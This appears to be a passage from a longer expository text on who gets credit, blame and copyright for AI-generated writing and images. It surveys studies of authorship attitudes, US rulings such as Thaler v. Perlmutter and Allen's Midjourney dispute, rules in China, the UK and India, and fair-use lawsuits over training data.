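Earp and colleagues tested the credit-blame asymmetry with 1,802 people in the United Kingdom, the United States, China and Singapore. Each person read about Robin, who publishes a blog post after skimming it. Robin either wrote it by hand from information on the internet, generated it with a standard language model, or generated it with a model tuned on Robin's own earlier writing. The post was full of either useful information or disinformation. Participants rated how much of the credit or blame Robin deserved, from 0 to 100.

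The table shows how many points the average rating changed when Robin used a model instead of writing by hand. An asterisk marks statistically significant differences.

| Country | Credit, standard model | Credit, personal model | Blame, standard model | Blame, personal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | −18.5* | −4.2 | +11.4* | +13.2* |
| United States | −24.7* | −7.2 | +5.5 | +2.7 |
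| China | −11.8* | −6.7 | −3.1 | +2.2 |

Singapore is missing because a programming error showed information about language models to its handwriting group, and the researchers dropped that group. Among the remaining Singaporean participants, Robin received 17.6 points more credit with the personal model than with the standard one.

The results mostly fit the predicted asymmetry. Using a standard model reduced Robin's credit in all three countries but did not significantly reduce blame in any of them. In the United Kingdom it increased blame, which the team had not predicted. One American participant explained the general attitude: "If you publish it under your name, it's your responsibility."

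A personal model restored much of the lost credit, and several participants said the post was based on Robin's own earlier work. Credit for using the personal model was not significantly lower than credit for writing by hand, but that doesn't show the two are equal, because the gap among American participants was still 7 points and each group had only about 77 people on average. Chinese participants did not give significantly more credit for using the personal model than for using the standard one.

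The team also found that people gave Robin more blame for bad posts than credit for good ones, but credit and blame are different scales, so a 60 for blame may not mean as much as a 60 for credit. The changes in the table are better evidence, though they come from a 2023 survey, when many participants had little experience of language models. The team also excluded about a fifth of the British and American participants for failing a comprehension check.

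Robin also did the same thing in the helpful and harmful versions, so the experiment is a fairly direct test of how luck affects credit and blame. The participants who gave Robin a good deal of credit for a post Robin had barely read were presumably judging the result, or the work behind it, rather than how carefully Robin had checked it.

### Signing what one did not write

People also have to decide what to claim for themselves. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) had 30 people produce postcards from New York in four ways: writing one unaided, editing up to 30 words of a generated one, choosing one of three generated ones, and accepting the one they were given. The participants uploaded each postcard to a blog with a blank field for the author's name, and rated whether the text belonged more to them or to the AI.

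Participants felt that the generated postcards belonged mainly to the AI, but most signed their own names. For each of the three methods that used AI, only six or seven of the 30 mentioned it in the author field. Editing made people feel more in control than choosing or accepting did, but it did not significantly increase their sense that the text was theirs. Choosing one of three texts made no clear difference to either feeling. This fits how little information such a choice carries, at most 1.6 bits, although 30 people are too few to rule out a modest effect.

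The second study had 96 participants. Each received two finished postcards, one supposedly by an AI and one by a person called Sasha, although GPT-3 had written them all. This time participants chose the author from a menu, and 71 named the AI for its postcard, while 79 named Sasha for the other. Draxler and colleagues report this difference as highly significant, with a test value of 31.92, but the test they name cannot give a value above 8 when the totals differ by only eight people. The evidence that people credit a human ghostwriter more readily than an AI is therefore weaker than it looks.

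When participants accepted a generated postcard, 23 percent credited the AI in the study with a blank byline field, and 74 percent did in the study with a menu. Other details changed between the studies, but the menu probably made many people think of an option they had not considered. If so, bylines are a poor guide to what people believe about authorship, because a small change to a form can change them so much. The correlation between feeling that the text belonged to the AI and crediting it was only 0.24.

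Some participants gave reasons for not crediting the AI. One compared it to Word or Google Docs, which nobody credits. Another feared that friends would be offended to learn that the sender hadn't bothered to write the message. Postcards are a special case because part of their value is the effort someone put into writing them.

Programmers also feel less ownership of their work when they use AI. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students who used ChatGPT considered an average of 44.6 percent of their submitted code their own, compared with 80.8 percent for students who could use only Google. In the Google group, 13 of 26 students claimed sole authorship, but only 2 of the 29 ChatGPT users did. Eleven of the ChatGPT users would have listed ChatGPT as a co-author or the main author.

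As AI does more of the programming, people's willingness to answer for the code seems to fall less than their feeling that it is theirs. *Whose Code Is It?* (Seo, Deldari and Mentis, 2026) studied 30 people who programmed with varying amounts of AI help. According to Camargo's summary, as the AI's share grew, participants felt less ownership of the code and attributed more of it to the AI, but their willingness to be accountable for production systems stayed comparatively stable. This matches the distinction in Camargo's enrolment example, since people can take charge of a program they didn't write. However, the study is small and covers only what people say they would accept, and some may be less willing after a real failure.

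*Vibe Coding in Product Teams* (2025) describes a similar view among people who build software by telling an AI what they want. They saw responsibility as a human duty and thought a product belonged to whoever had the idea and guided the work, not to the person or AI that carried it out.

People also don't treat responsibility as a fixed amount to divide. *Examining the Use and Impact of an AI Code Assistant* (2024) surveyed users of a company's code assistant. Of these users, 89.2 percent said they had a responsibility to keep copyrighted material out of their code, and 96.2 percent said the assistant had one, so most must have said both. When the Shapley value splits $100, a larger share for one person leaves less for the others, but two people can each be fully responsible for checking the same poster.

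### What these judgments can settle

Epstein and colleagues warn that their findings describe what people think, not who ought to be accountable. Most people might wrongly blame the volunteer who typed the prompt, for example, only because they have never heard of the company that trained the model. The experiments also leave out the hardest part of a real case, which is finding out who did what. Participants who read about Alice and Timmy were told what each of them had done, whereas the residents looking at the waiter know only that he is there.

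*Owning what one did not make* separates four things that people tend to blur together when they say "responsibility": whether users feel answerable, whether they feel that the work is theirs, whether they are in fact responsible, and whether an audience blames them. A questionnaire can measure all of these except whether users are in fact responsible, which depends on what they knew, controlled and had a duty to do. A user who feels no connection to a generated article still has to check it before publishing it.

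Public opinion counts for more in questions of credit than of blame, because credit partly depends on convention. Convention is the only reason readers assume that the person named on a novel wrote it but don't assume the same about a political speech. If most people came to assume that signed birthday poems were generated, signing one would no longer mislead people. Surveys can show when such expectations change and which disclosures readers want in the meantime. But blame would remain in the earlier cases, because a change in expectations would not make the waiter less insulting or excuse the committee for not having looked.

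## Who can own the copyright in a generated work

Suppose nobody minds the waiter and the heron poster is a great success. A souvenir company prints the heron on 5,000 tea towels without asking. The festival committee can stop the company only if somebody owns the copyright in the picture, and under American law there may be no copyright owner.

### Originality, ideas and expression

Copyright gives the owner of a work the exclusive right to copy it, distribute it and base new works on it. In the United States it lasts for the author's life plus 70 years. The Copyright Act of 1976 protects "original works of authorship" fixed in a lasting form, such as paper or a computer file.

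A work is original if its author created it without copying and used at least a little creativity. The Supreme Court set out this test in 1991 in *Feist*, a case about a telephone directory. The publisher had worked to collect the names and numbers, but it had not created those facts, and listing them alphabetically was not creative. Since *Feist*, effort alone has not been enough for copyright.

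Copyright also covers only expression, not ideas. A heron playing a double bass is an idea, which any illustrator may draw, while the line of a particular heron's neck, its colours and its place on the page are expression. The rule stops one person from claiming every picture of a musical bird, but it also leaves the user of an image model with no protection for the idea of the heron, which was their most original contribution to the poster.

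An author owns the copyright as soon as the work exists, even without registering it. But the owner of an American work generally can't sue a copier until the Copyright Office, the federal agency that keeps the register, has registered the work or refused to. Registering early also makes some kinds of damages available. The Office examines about half a million applications a year, so it had to decide how to treat generated pictures before most courts did.

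### Only a human being can be an author

The Copyright Office first raised the question of computer authorship in a 1966 report. It wrote that the crucial question was whether a person had created the work with the computer as an assisting instrument, or whether the machine had conceived and executed it. Courts have since refused copyright protection for works attributed to other non-human creators. One appeals court held that a wildflower garden owed its form to nature and so had no author. Another held in 1997 that copyright does not protect the creations of divine beings, and in 2018 the same court rejected a lawsuit brought in the name of a monkey that had taken photographs of itself.

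Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, deliberately tested this human authorship requirement. In 2019 he applied to register a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, naming his program, the Creativity Machine, as the author and himself as the owner. He wrote that the machine had created the picture autonomously, and later told the lawyers who wrote an article on Mondaq that he had neither prompted the program nor edited the picture. The Office refused to register it, and Thaler sued.

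The main ruling is *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), in which the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. held that an author must be human. The Copyright Act does not define "author", so the judges checked whether its provisions would make sense if the author were a machine. An author owns the copyright from the moment of creation, but a machine can't own property. The copyright lasts until 70 years after the author's death, some rights pass to the author's widow or grandchildren, and a transfer needs a signature, none of which fits a machine. Joint authors must also intend to combine their work, and machines don't have intentions.

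The judges relied on these provisions together, and on the Office's interpretation, which was already settled when Congress passed the Act. They acknowledged that no single provision is decisive. An author need not have children, and married women in the nineteenth century were authors even when the law barred them from owning their copyrights.

Thaler pointed out that a corporation can count as an author, since under the rule on works made for hire the employer is "considered the author" of what an employee creates on the job. The judges answered that the word "considered" means the employer receives a right that began with a human creator. Thaler also argued that the Creativity Machine was his employee, but the machine had no such right to transfer.

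The court did not decide whether the Constitution also requires a human author. If it does, Congress could not change the rule. The court also did not decide whether building and running the program made Thaler himself the author, because he had given up that argument before the Copyright Office. The judges added that people can still own works they make with AI, as long as the author is the person who "created, operated, or used" the AI. That wording could cover a programmer as well as a user, but it leaves unclear how much either must do.

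### What the Supreme Court's refusal means

On 2 March 2026, the Supreme Court refused without comment to hear Thaler's case (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). The refusal ended his attempt to register this picture and left the D.C. Circuit's ruling in force. Federal trial courts in Washington, D.C. must follow that ruling. Courts elsewhere may disagree, but none has yet accepted a non-human author, and the Copyright Office applies the same rule to applicants from every state.

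The refusal does not mean that the Supreme Court agrees with the ruling. When the Court turned down a murder case, Justice Felix Frankfurter (1956) wrote that its refusal "in no wise implies that this Court approves the decision". In another case, he explained that a refusal means only that fewer than four of the nine justices thought the Court should take the case.

It also doesn't settle how much a person must contribute. The government's lawyers, Sauer, Shumate and colleagues (2026), urged the justices to refuse the case in *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition*, stressing that Thaler had denied making any creative contribution. The case therefore raised only the question of whether a machine can be an author. Crouch's *Government Urges Supreme Court to Deny AI Copyright Case* (2026) calls this a strategic reframing that left the harder questions about collaboration between people and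 AI for later. IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Denies Thaler’s Latest Attempt to Register Copyright to AI-Generated Image* (2026) reports that both sides of the debate had asked the Court to clarify the law.

Very few people are in Thaler's position, because almost anyone who wants a copyright will say that a person did something creative. Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* therefore predicts that the human authorship requirement will have little practical effect. That prediction may be too optimistic for people who only write prompts.

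### Jason Allen's 624 prompts

Jason Allen made *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* with Midjourney, and it won an art competition in Colorado in 2022. When he applied to register it that September, he named himself as the only author and did not mention AI. The US Copyright Office learned about Midjourney from the news coverage and asked him for details.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts what Allen said he did. He entered prompts at least 624 times, and Midjourney returned four pictures each time. He picked one, had Midjourney make four variations of it, and chose one of those. He then enlarged the picture, used Photoshop to correct flaws and adjust details, and enlarged it again with another program.

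Allen would not show the Office his prompts. He said disclosing them could be like explaining a magic trick, which seems less impressive once people know how it works. He described them only in general terms, as covering the subject, tone, colours, composition and period style.

The examiner agreed that Allen had added creative work after Midjourney produced the picture, and offered to register that part if he excluded the rest. Allen wanted to register the whole picture, and the Office refused. He asked it twice to reconsider, lost both times, and sued in the federal court in Colorado. The Artificial Inventor Project's *Allen v Perlmutter* dates his request for judgment to 25 August 2025. The government replied on 16 January 2026 and asked for judgment in its own favour. By mid-2026 the court had not ruled.

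### Is prompting like taking a photograph?

Allen's main comparison is with photography. In 1884 the Supreme Court held in *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* that Napoleon Sarony was the author of his portrait of Oscar Wilde, although a camera had formed the image. Allen argues from this case that a person can be the author of a picture made with a machine rather than by hand. He also argues that courts protect photographs that owe a lot to luck.

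The U.S. Copyright Office accepts that an author may use a machine, but notes that Sarony won because he had posed Wilde, chosen and arranged the costume and draperies, set the light and shade, and drawn out the expression on Wilde's face. The Office finds nothing comparable in Allen's account of his prompts. Allen did not claim to have specified the number of people in the picture, the colours of particular dresses or the position of the lights.

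The argument from luck does not support Allen's full claim, either. One of the cases he cites is about a photograph of a father carrying his daughter on his shoulders. The court held that the photographer's copyright did not cover the pose, the clothes or the church behind them, because he had not created those things. If Midjourney's output is like the scene in front of a camera, Allen would own only what he added to it, which is roughly what the Copyright Office offered him.

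The Office compares a user who prompts to a client who commissions a painting. A client who describes the picture, looks at several attempts and accepts one is not its painter. Courts have applied the same reasoning to other kinds of work. They held that a woman who told programmers what her company's software should do was not an author of the software, and that a builder who gave a draughtsman a thumbnail sketch of a house was not an author of the plans, even though he approved them.

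People can sometimes be authors without doing the physical work. In a 1991 case, a man gave a printing firm a series of maps and detailed directions for combining them. The court held that he could be the author of the combined map, because the printer had merely transcribed his expression. So the dispute is about whether Midjourney's role was more like the printer's or a painter's.

The Office's evidence that Midjourney acted like the painter includes twelve pictures it produced from one prompt, "celadon owl pitcher" (celadon is a grey-green glaze). All twelve show a green ceramic owl, but the shape, the shade of green and the eyes vary widely. For another prompt, which described a happy white bunny with low ears, Midjourney returned four bunnies, several with high ears, one with an ear missing and at least one that looked unhappy. The company told users in its instructions that Midjourney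 would randomise anything they left out, and that asking for a party with "no cake" would probably produce a cake.

These examples show that a short prompt leaves most of the expression open. They are weaker evidence about Allen's prompts, which were presumably much longer. Ruan and colleagues found that pictures made from long prompts resemble one another more, even in details the prompts never mention. Allen could have addressed this by giving the Office his last prompt and a dozen pictures made from it. He chose to keep his prompts private, and the court considers only the evidence that the Office had.

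Allen also emphasises how long he worked, but after *Feist*, effort does not count towards copyright. The U.S. Copyright Office goes further and treats his 624 attempts as a sign that he could not control the result and had to keep trying until he got something acceptable. That inference is less convincing, because a photographer who shoots several rolls of film to get one good frame still owns the copyright in every frame, having made them all.

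### Adopting an accident

Allen argues that he became the author when he adopted the picture as his own. He relies on *Alfred Bell v. Catalda*, a 1951 case about engravers who made prints of old paintings. The court held that the prints were original because they differed from the paintings. It then remarked that the differences could have been accidents, caused by bad eyesight or the shock of a clap of thunder. "Having hit upon such a variation unintentionally, the 'author' may adopt it", the judges wrote. Hedrick uses the same remark to argue that programmers can claim a model's accidental results.

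The Office answers that the passage is dictum, a comment the court did not need to make to decide the case. It also argues that the engravers' accidents happened to their own work. An engraver whose hand slips has still cut the line. Allen's image did not come from a slip of his own hand, so he wants to adopt expression that came from someone or something else. Approving that expression does not make him its author, just as approval does not make a client the author of a commissioned work or a gardener the author of a flower.

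This seems to be the better reading of the case. If adoption were enough, Thaler could have become the author of his machine's picture by deciding that he liked it, and a collector could become the author of a shell. Allen concedes in his motion that choosing a shell on a beach may not make someone the shell's owner. Bloomberg Government's *Denial of Copyright to AI ‘Author’ Affirmed by D.C. Circuit* reports a middle position from a commentator named Ghosh, who agrees that unintended features can be part of a person's work but thinks AI supplies much more of the creativity than older tools did.

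### Which kind of user could win?

A ruling for Allen would not necessarily give him the copyright. The court is reviewing whether the U.S. Copyright Office acted reasonably and within the law, and the Office argues that the judge could at most order it to reconsider his application. The case also concerns a 2022 version of Midjourney, and in a footnote the Office sets aside newer models that let users edit a picture by describing changes. Nothing in the record suggests that Allen's first 623 prompts affected how Midjourney processed the 624th, and each time he could only accept or reject a whole picture.

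Newer tools will make the U.S. Copyright Office's two main arguments against authorship by prompting lead to different conclusions. *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) concluded that prompts alone, with the technology then available, did not give users enough control to be authors. But a user who now asks for a longer neck, a lower tail and a yellower sky, and gets exactly those changes each time, has a good deal of control. The Office's other argument compares the user to someone who commissions an artist. A client who sends a portrait back twenty times with precise corrections still isn't the painter. A persistent user of a precise tool might therefore become an author under the first argument, but under the second, prompting will never be enough, however well the model follows instructions.

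People can avoid the problem by putting their own expression into the picture. A user who draws a heron and has a model colour it still owns the copyright in the drawing. In 2023 the Office registered *Rose Enigma*, which the artist Kristina Kashtanova made by giving an image model a pen-and-ink drawing, but limited the registration to the parts of the drawing that remained visible.

### What selection can earn

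Kashtanova is better known for *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book with pictures from Midjourney. The Office registered the book without knowing about the AI and reopened the case when it found out. Although Kashtanova had used hundreds or thousands of prompts, the Office decided in February 2023 that they were not the author of the pictures. It accepted that they had written the text, and had chosen and arranged the pictures with the text on each page, and it replaced the registration with one that covered those contributions. It also said that changes to individual pictures could qualify for copyright if they were creative enough.

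The Office applied similar reasoning to a single picture in January 2025. Kent Keirsey, chief executive of the software company Invoke, had generated a base image for *A Single Piece of American Cheese* and then replaced one region after another, choosing what to put in each. The Office first refused to register the picture. After he supplied a recording of the process, it registered the selection, coordination and arrangement of the generated material, but not the material itself.

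In the Office's view, choosing one finished picture is different because the person has not combined anything. Someone who arranges pictures has made the arrangement, even if they did not make the pictures. The distinction has little to do with how much a choice narrows down the possibilities. A page of five generated pictures might be protected where a single chosen picture would not be, even though choosing one picture from Allen's 2,496 can supply up to 11.3 bits of information and ordering the five supplies at most 6.9, since there are only 120 possible orders.

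The table gives the Office's position on the common cases, except for the last row, which is an inference from the others.

| What the person did | What the registration can cover |
|---|---|
| Wrote prompts and kept one picture | Nothing |
| Wrote prompts, kept one picture and retouched it | The retouching, if it is creative enough |
| Wrote a story and arranged generated pictures with it | The text and the arrangement |
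| Built one picture by choosing and placing generated parts | The selection and arrangement of the parts |
| Drew a picture and had a model rework it | Whatever still shows of the drawing |
| Had software generate, choose and arrange everything | Probably nothing |

The registrations are narrow. A souvenir company that copied one picture from Kashtanova's comic, without the text or page layout, would probably not infringe the copyright, but a competitor that copied a whole page probably would. Copyright in Allen's retouching would protect him only against copying of the retouched details, and most of the final picture, including its subjects, poses and lighting, is nearly identical to what Midjourney produced.

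Even so, the Office doesn't refuse registration just because a work was made with AI. It had registered hundreds of works containing generated material by January 2025, and thousands a year later. If the generated part is more than trivial, applicants need only describe it briefly and exclude it from their claim.

### When software selects and arranges

The festival committee now asks an AI agent for a twelve-page souvenir booklet. The agent generates 300 pictures, has a scorer pick 20, decides which go together and lays out the pages. A committee member who did the same choosing and layout by hand would have a good claim to copyright in the arrangement. But if a person must create the expression, an arrangement made only by software has no author, and neither do the pictures. The committee would own the copyright in any articles its members wrote for the booklet, and perhaps in nothing else.

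Setting up the software might support a copyright claim, but that claim is harder to make. The Copyright Act excludes methods and systems as well as ideas, so a rule such as "use the 20 highest-scoring pictures" is unlikely to be protected. An artist who fits a scorer to 5,000 personal ratings puts far more taste into the choice, but the ratings are still a method for choosing pictures and don't arrange any particular page. No court seems to have decided such a case. Harold Cohen would have had a stronger claim to the drawings made by his program AARON, because his code described how to draw an arm or a thigh.

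Giving the copyright to the developer would not solve the problem. Thirty programmers who never imagined the heron did not express it either, and a company can own a work made for hire only if a human employee created it. Some AI companies' terms of service transfer to the user whatever rights the company has in an output, but a company can't transfer a copyright that never existed.

The Office can't tell from the finished booklet who arranged it. It learned about the use of AI in *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* from the press, not from Allen's application. A committee member could claim to have laid out the pages, and the Office would probably believe it unless someone challenged the claim. Lying is risky, because a court can invalidate a registration if the applicant knowingly left out a required exclusion. But the rule still favors people who keep quiet about software over those who disclose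 it.

### Other countries' answers

Chinese courts have been more willing to treat prompting as authorship. A man named Li made a portrait of a young woman with Stable Diffusion, and a blogger used the image without permission. In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court found that Li had expressed his own judgment by choosing and ordering the prompts, setting the parameters and adjusting them after seeing early results. It recognised him as the author and awarded him 500 yuan, about $70. Li's method was much like Allen's, so the two legal systems may reach opposite results on similar facts.

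Chinese courts still expect evidence of the creative process. In 2025 a court in Zhangjiagang rejected a designer's claim to copyright in Midjourney pictures of a children's chair, partly because she could not show how she had developed them. The Beijing Internet Court also ruled that year against a claimant who had kept no records of the creative process and offered a later reconstruction instead. Allen might therefore have lost in Beijing too, because he refused to disclose his prompts. Judging what each user did is fairer than applying a general rule about prompts, but people who generate pictures casually rarely keep such records.

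The United Kingdom's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 covers computer-generated works with no human author. It treats the person who made "the arrangements necessary" for the work's creation as its author, and the copyright lasts 50 years from the year the work was made. Thaler might have had a stronger claim there, since he built and ran the Creativity Machine. For the heron, the author could be the user who typed the prompt, the committee that commissioned the poster or the company that trained the model.

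An English court applied the rule in 2006 to the images shown on screen during a video game. It held that their author was the person who designed the game's images and wrote its software, not the player, who had contributed no artistic skill. With generative AI, the prompter does more than the player did, but the model's developer does much less to design each picture than the programmer did. The rule also fits poorly with the requirement that a work be original, because English courts now usually judge originality by the author's own creative choices. In a consultation that opened in December 2024, the British government leaned towards abolishing the rule unless respondents showed that it was useful.

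India's copyright law has similar wording, treating the person who "causes the work to be created" as the author of a computer-generated work. In 2020 the Indian Copyright Office registered a picture called *Suryast* with a program, RAGHAV, and the lawyer Ankit Sahni as co-authors. The following year it sent Sahni a notice withdrawing the registration. Sahni could perhaps have been the only author under Indian law, much as the D.C. Circuit left room for a person who used a machine to be the author.

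### Should generated works have owners at all?

If the heron has no author, it is in the public domain, and the souvenir company can print its tea towels. The main argument for leaving it there is that copyright exists to encourage people to make new works for the public's benefit. The D.C. Circuit pointed out that machines do not respond to economic incentives. Their users do, but a user needs little encouragement to produce a picture that takes a few seconds and costs almost nothing. An exclusive right lasting a lifetime plus 70 years would therefore restrict how the public can use the picture and lead to few extra pictures.

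Exclusive rights would also be easy to accumulate. A company could generate 10 million pictures a day and threaten to sue anyone whose work resembled one of them. It would win only against people who had copied, because someone who creates the same picture independently does not infringe. But a small business might rather pay than prove it had never seen a picture on the company's website.

If outputs are left in the public domain, people who use AI can still own what they write, draw or arrange, and the festival can use trademark law to stop others from misusing its name. The U.S. Copyright Office recommended against changing the law after considering more than 10,000 comments. Leaving outputs in the public domain also avoids giving a user a monopoly over a 1950s style that came mostly from other people's posters. Whether those people could sue over the heron is a separate question.

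Andres Guadamuz, the legal scholar who writes the blog TechnoLlama, objects to the case for the public domain because of its effect on software. That case is easiest to accept for a picture made in a few seconds, but computer code is also copyrighted text, and AI now writes much of it. If prompting is not authorship, large parts of commercial programs may have no copyright owner, and companies would lose a right they have long relied on.

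Open-source projects could lose as much as companies. Under a common type of licence, anyone may use and change a program for free, as long as they release their modified version on the same terms. This condition is enforceable because the program's authors can sue people who ignore it. If an AI agent wrote the program from a short request, nobody could sue for copyright infringement, and a company could take the code, improve it and keep the improvements secret.

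Companies can also protect software by keeping the code secret, running it on their own computers or having customers sign contracts. Programmers who decide how the parts of a program fit together may own that arrangement, much as Kashtanova owns the layout of a comic. But secrecy doesn't help people who publish their code, and a contract binds only those who agreed to it. Most projects don't record which lines a person wrote, so a programmer might not be able to find the generated lines, which the Office requires applicants to exclude from a registration.

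The objection is therefore strongest for published code that people have directed closely but not typed. It doesn't show that a person who typed a fourteen-word prompt should own the copyright in the heron picture. A legislature could create a separate, short right for software, perhaps lasting five or ten years, that doesn't cover pictures. It would still have to decide whether the right belonged to the developer of the model, the programmer who asked for the code or the employer who paid for both. The British rule on "arrangements necessary" has left that question to the courts since 1988.

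## What copyright gives the people whose work trained the model

Suppose the designer of the 1956 airline poster sees the heron on a wall and recognises the flat colours and the lettering. Suppose also that the designer still owns the copyright in the poster and can prove that it was among the 2 billion training pictures. The designer could bring two lawsuits, one claiming that the heron is a copy of the poster and the other claiming that the developer infringed by copying the poster to train the model.

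The poster mostly gave the model a tiny change to its parameters and, together with thousands of similar posters, a style. Copyright covers neither, because it protects only particular expression. The designer may therefore have influenced the heron and still have no copyright claim to it.

### Suing over an output

The Congressional Research Service's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright Law* explains that, under American law, a copyright owner who sues over an output must prove that the defendant actually copied the work and that the output is substantially similar to it. Proof that a model trained on the work can help establish copying. Courts have no precise test for substantial similarity. Some compare the "total concept and feel" of the two works, and others ask whether an ordinary person would fail to tell them apart.

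Better tracing would help only to prove copying. Even if a perfect attribution method showed that the heron would have been half as likely without the 1956 poster, a judge would still compare the two pictures and see a bird with a double bass in one and an aeroplane over a beach in the other. The colours and lettering belong to a style, which any illustrator may use. For the same reason, a picture requested in the style of a living illustrator does not necessarily infringe her copyright, however much her work shaped it.

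A copyright claim over AI imitation can depend on how similar the new images are to the artist's own, as a dispute over book covers shows. Robert Santora, a freelance artist, had made covers for ten books by the thriller and romance writer Sandra Brown, according to Plagiarism Today's *Book Publishers Have a Major AI Problem* (2026). In June 2025 he sued the publisher, Hachette, alleging that it had used AI to make new covers that closely mimicked his. A federal judge in New York dismissed the claims in July 2026 because Santora had not shown substantial similarity between his art and the new covers, according to Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now*.

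Santora was better placed than almost any training data contributor, because he knew which company to sue and which covers to compare, and Hachette had a long connection with his work. But romance covers tend to look alike. Farella Braun + Martel's *Romancing the AI* lists dramatic lighting, striking couples, flowing fabrics and bold typography among the usual features, so two covers can share them all without either copying the other. The dismissal may not be final, and it concerns only these covers. But a contributor who has to find one poster's trace among 2 billion pictures would have to make the same comparison with much weaker evidence.

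Owners of famous characters have stronger claims. Copyright sometimes protects a character separately from the films it appears in, so a new picture of the character can infringe even if no film contains that scene. Disney and Universal are suing Midjourney over pictures of characters from *Star Wars*, *Frozen* and the Minions films. Authors whose books a model can reproduce nearly word for word also have specific evidence to show a judge. Most contributors have neither a famous character nor a near-verbatim copy of their work to point to.

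### Suing over the training

A developer has to copy works to train a model on them, and that copying can infringe copyright regardless of what the model later produces. The designer would only need to show that the 1956 poster was in the dataset. Copyright owners have filed more than 150 lawsuits against AI companies in the United States, generally on the ground that the companies copied their works for training.

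The developers' main defence is fair use, a rule that excuses some copying without permission. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the original. A use that serves a new purpose, such as parody, is "transformative", which favours the defendant. The table shows which side each factor favoured in three rulings on training.

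| Factor | *Bartz v. Anthropic* | *Kadrey v. Meta* | *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (trial court) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the use | Developer | Developer | Owner |
| Nature of the work | Owner | Owner | Developer |
| Amount copied | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Effect on the market | Developer | Developer, for lack of contrary evidence | Owner |
| Was the training fair use? | Yes | Yes | No |

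In *Bartz*, three authors sued Anthropic over books it had used to train Claude. Anthropic had bought and scanned some books and downloaded others from pirate sites. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup held that training and scanning the purchased books were fair use, but that downloading pirated books and keeping them in a permanent "central library" was not.

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case, and the court gave final approval in July 2026. Shimel (2026), in *Does Copyright Law Lose to National Security?*, puts the number of eligible titles at roughly 500,000, which works out at about $3,000 each. Anthropic had a strong reason to settle, because American law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 per infringed work without proof of loss, with the upper end reserved for wilful infringement. For 500,000 works, damages could have been between $375 million and $75 billion.

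The settlement is the largest known copyright payment in the United States, but its payments don't depend on how much a book influenced the model. A bestseller that a model has largely memorised earns the same $3,000 as a manual that left no detectable trace. A book that Anthropic only bought and scanned earns nothing, however much Claude learned from it. The settlement also leaves Alsup's ruling on training in place. Some owners think they can get more in court. According to Entangled Text's *Owner of 26 Don't Sweat the Small Stuff books sues Anthropic* (2026), the company that owns those self-help titles opted out of the settlement and sued Anthropic and Meta on 19 November 2026, seeking up to $150,000 per book, fifty times the settlement's rate. The settlement's first payments, about 70 percent of each award, were due the following week.

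Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on a similar claim in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), two days after Alsup. Meta had downloaded books from pirate libraries to train its Llama models. Chhabria held that the downloading was part of the training and that both were fair use. But he made clear that Meta had won because the plaintiffs had brought so little evidence of harm to their sales. He thought that training on copyrighted books without permission would be unlawful in most cases. Skadden's *Fair Use and AI Training* (2025) quotes him as saying that "plaintiffs will often win" with better evidence.

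The plaintiffs in *Kadrey* could hardly have relied on reproduction instead. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B had barely memorised *Sandman Slim*, by the lead plaintiff, Richard Kadrey.

The third ruling reached the opposite conclusion. Westlaw, a legal research service owned by Thomson Reuters, sells access to court opinions and to headnotes, which are short summaries of the legal points in each opinion. A start-up, ROSS Intelligence, built a competing search engine that answered legal questions with passages from the opinions. A contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos for ROSS, each with a legal question and four to six passages labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. Many of the questions came from Westlaw headnotes.

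In *Thomson Reuters Enter. Ctr. GmbH v. Ross Intel. Inc*, the trial judge, Bibas (2025), reversed much of his own 2023 decision and ruled for Thomson Reuters. He examined 2,830 headnotes and found that no reasonable juror could doubt that 2,243 had been copied, because the questions in ROSS's training memos were so close to the headnotes and so far from the wording of the court opinions. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Court Rules That Developer's Use of Copyrighted Material to Train AI* explains that the fair use factor on the amount copied favoured ROSS because its customers never saw a headnote. ROSS still lost, because its product threatened Westlaw's business and a potential market in licensing headnotes as training data. So a contributor can win a copyright claim over training even if nothing in the output copies their work.

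The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit affirmed the ruling on 29 September 2026, in the first American appellate decision on fair use and AI training. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" because ROSS had used the headnotes for a very similar purpose and hoped to replace Westlaw. Montgomery-Reeves also noted that ROSS's program did not generate new text.

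How far the decision reaches is disputed. Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026) was written for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), by Authors Alliance, a group that favours broad fair use, objects that the judges misapplied merger, the rule that copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. The ruling helps owners most when a developer copies from a company in order to take its customers. An image model competes with illustrators for commissions, but not by replacing one particular airline poster from 1956.

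The biggest test is a set of cases that newspapers, authors and publishers have brought against OpenAI and Microsoft in New York. Both sides have asked outside groups for support, and on 1 September 2026 the Justice Department filed a statement supporting OpenAI. The department called training extraordinarily transformative and warned that restricting it would help China. The judge doesn't have to follow that view, and Shimel, a publisher who objects to it, points out that competition with China is not one of the four fair use factors.

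### Harm to a whole market

The dispute that matters most to people like the poster's designer is over the fourth fair use factor, harm to the market for the original work. Judges have usually looked for sales lost to a close substitute, such as a pirated edition. The theory of market dilution also counts sales lost to works that don't copy anyone's work.

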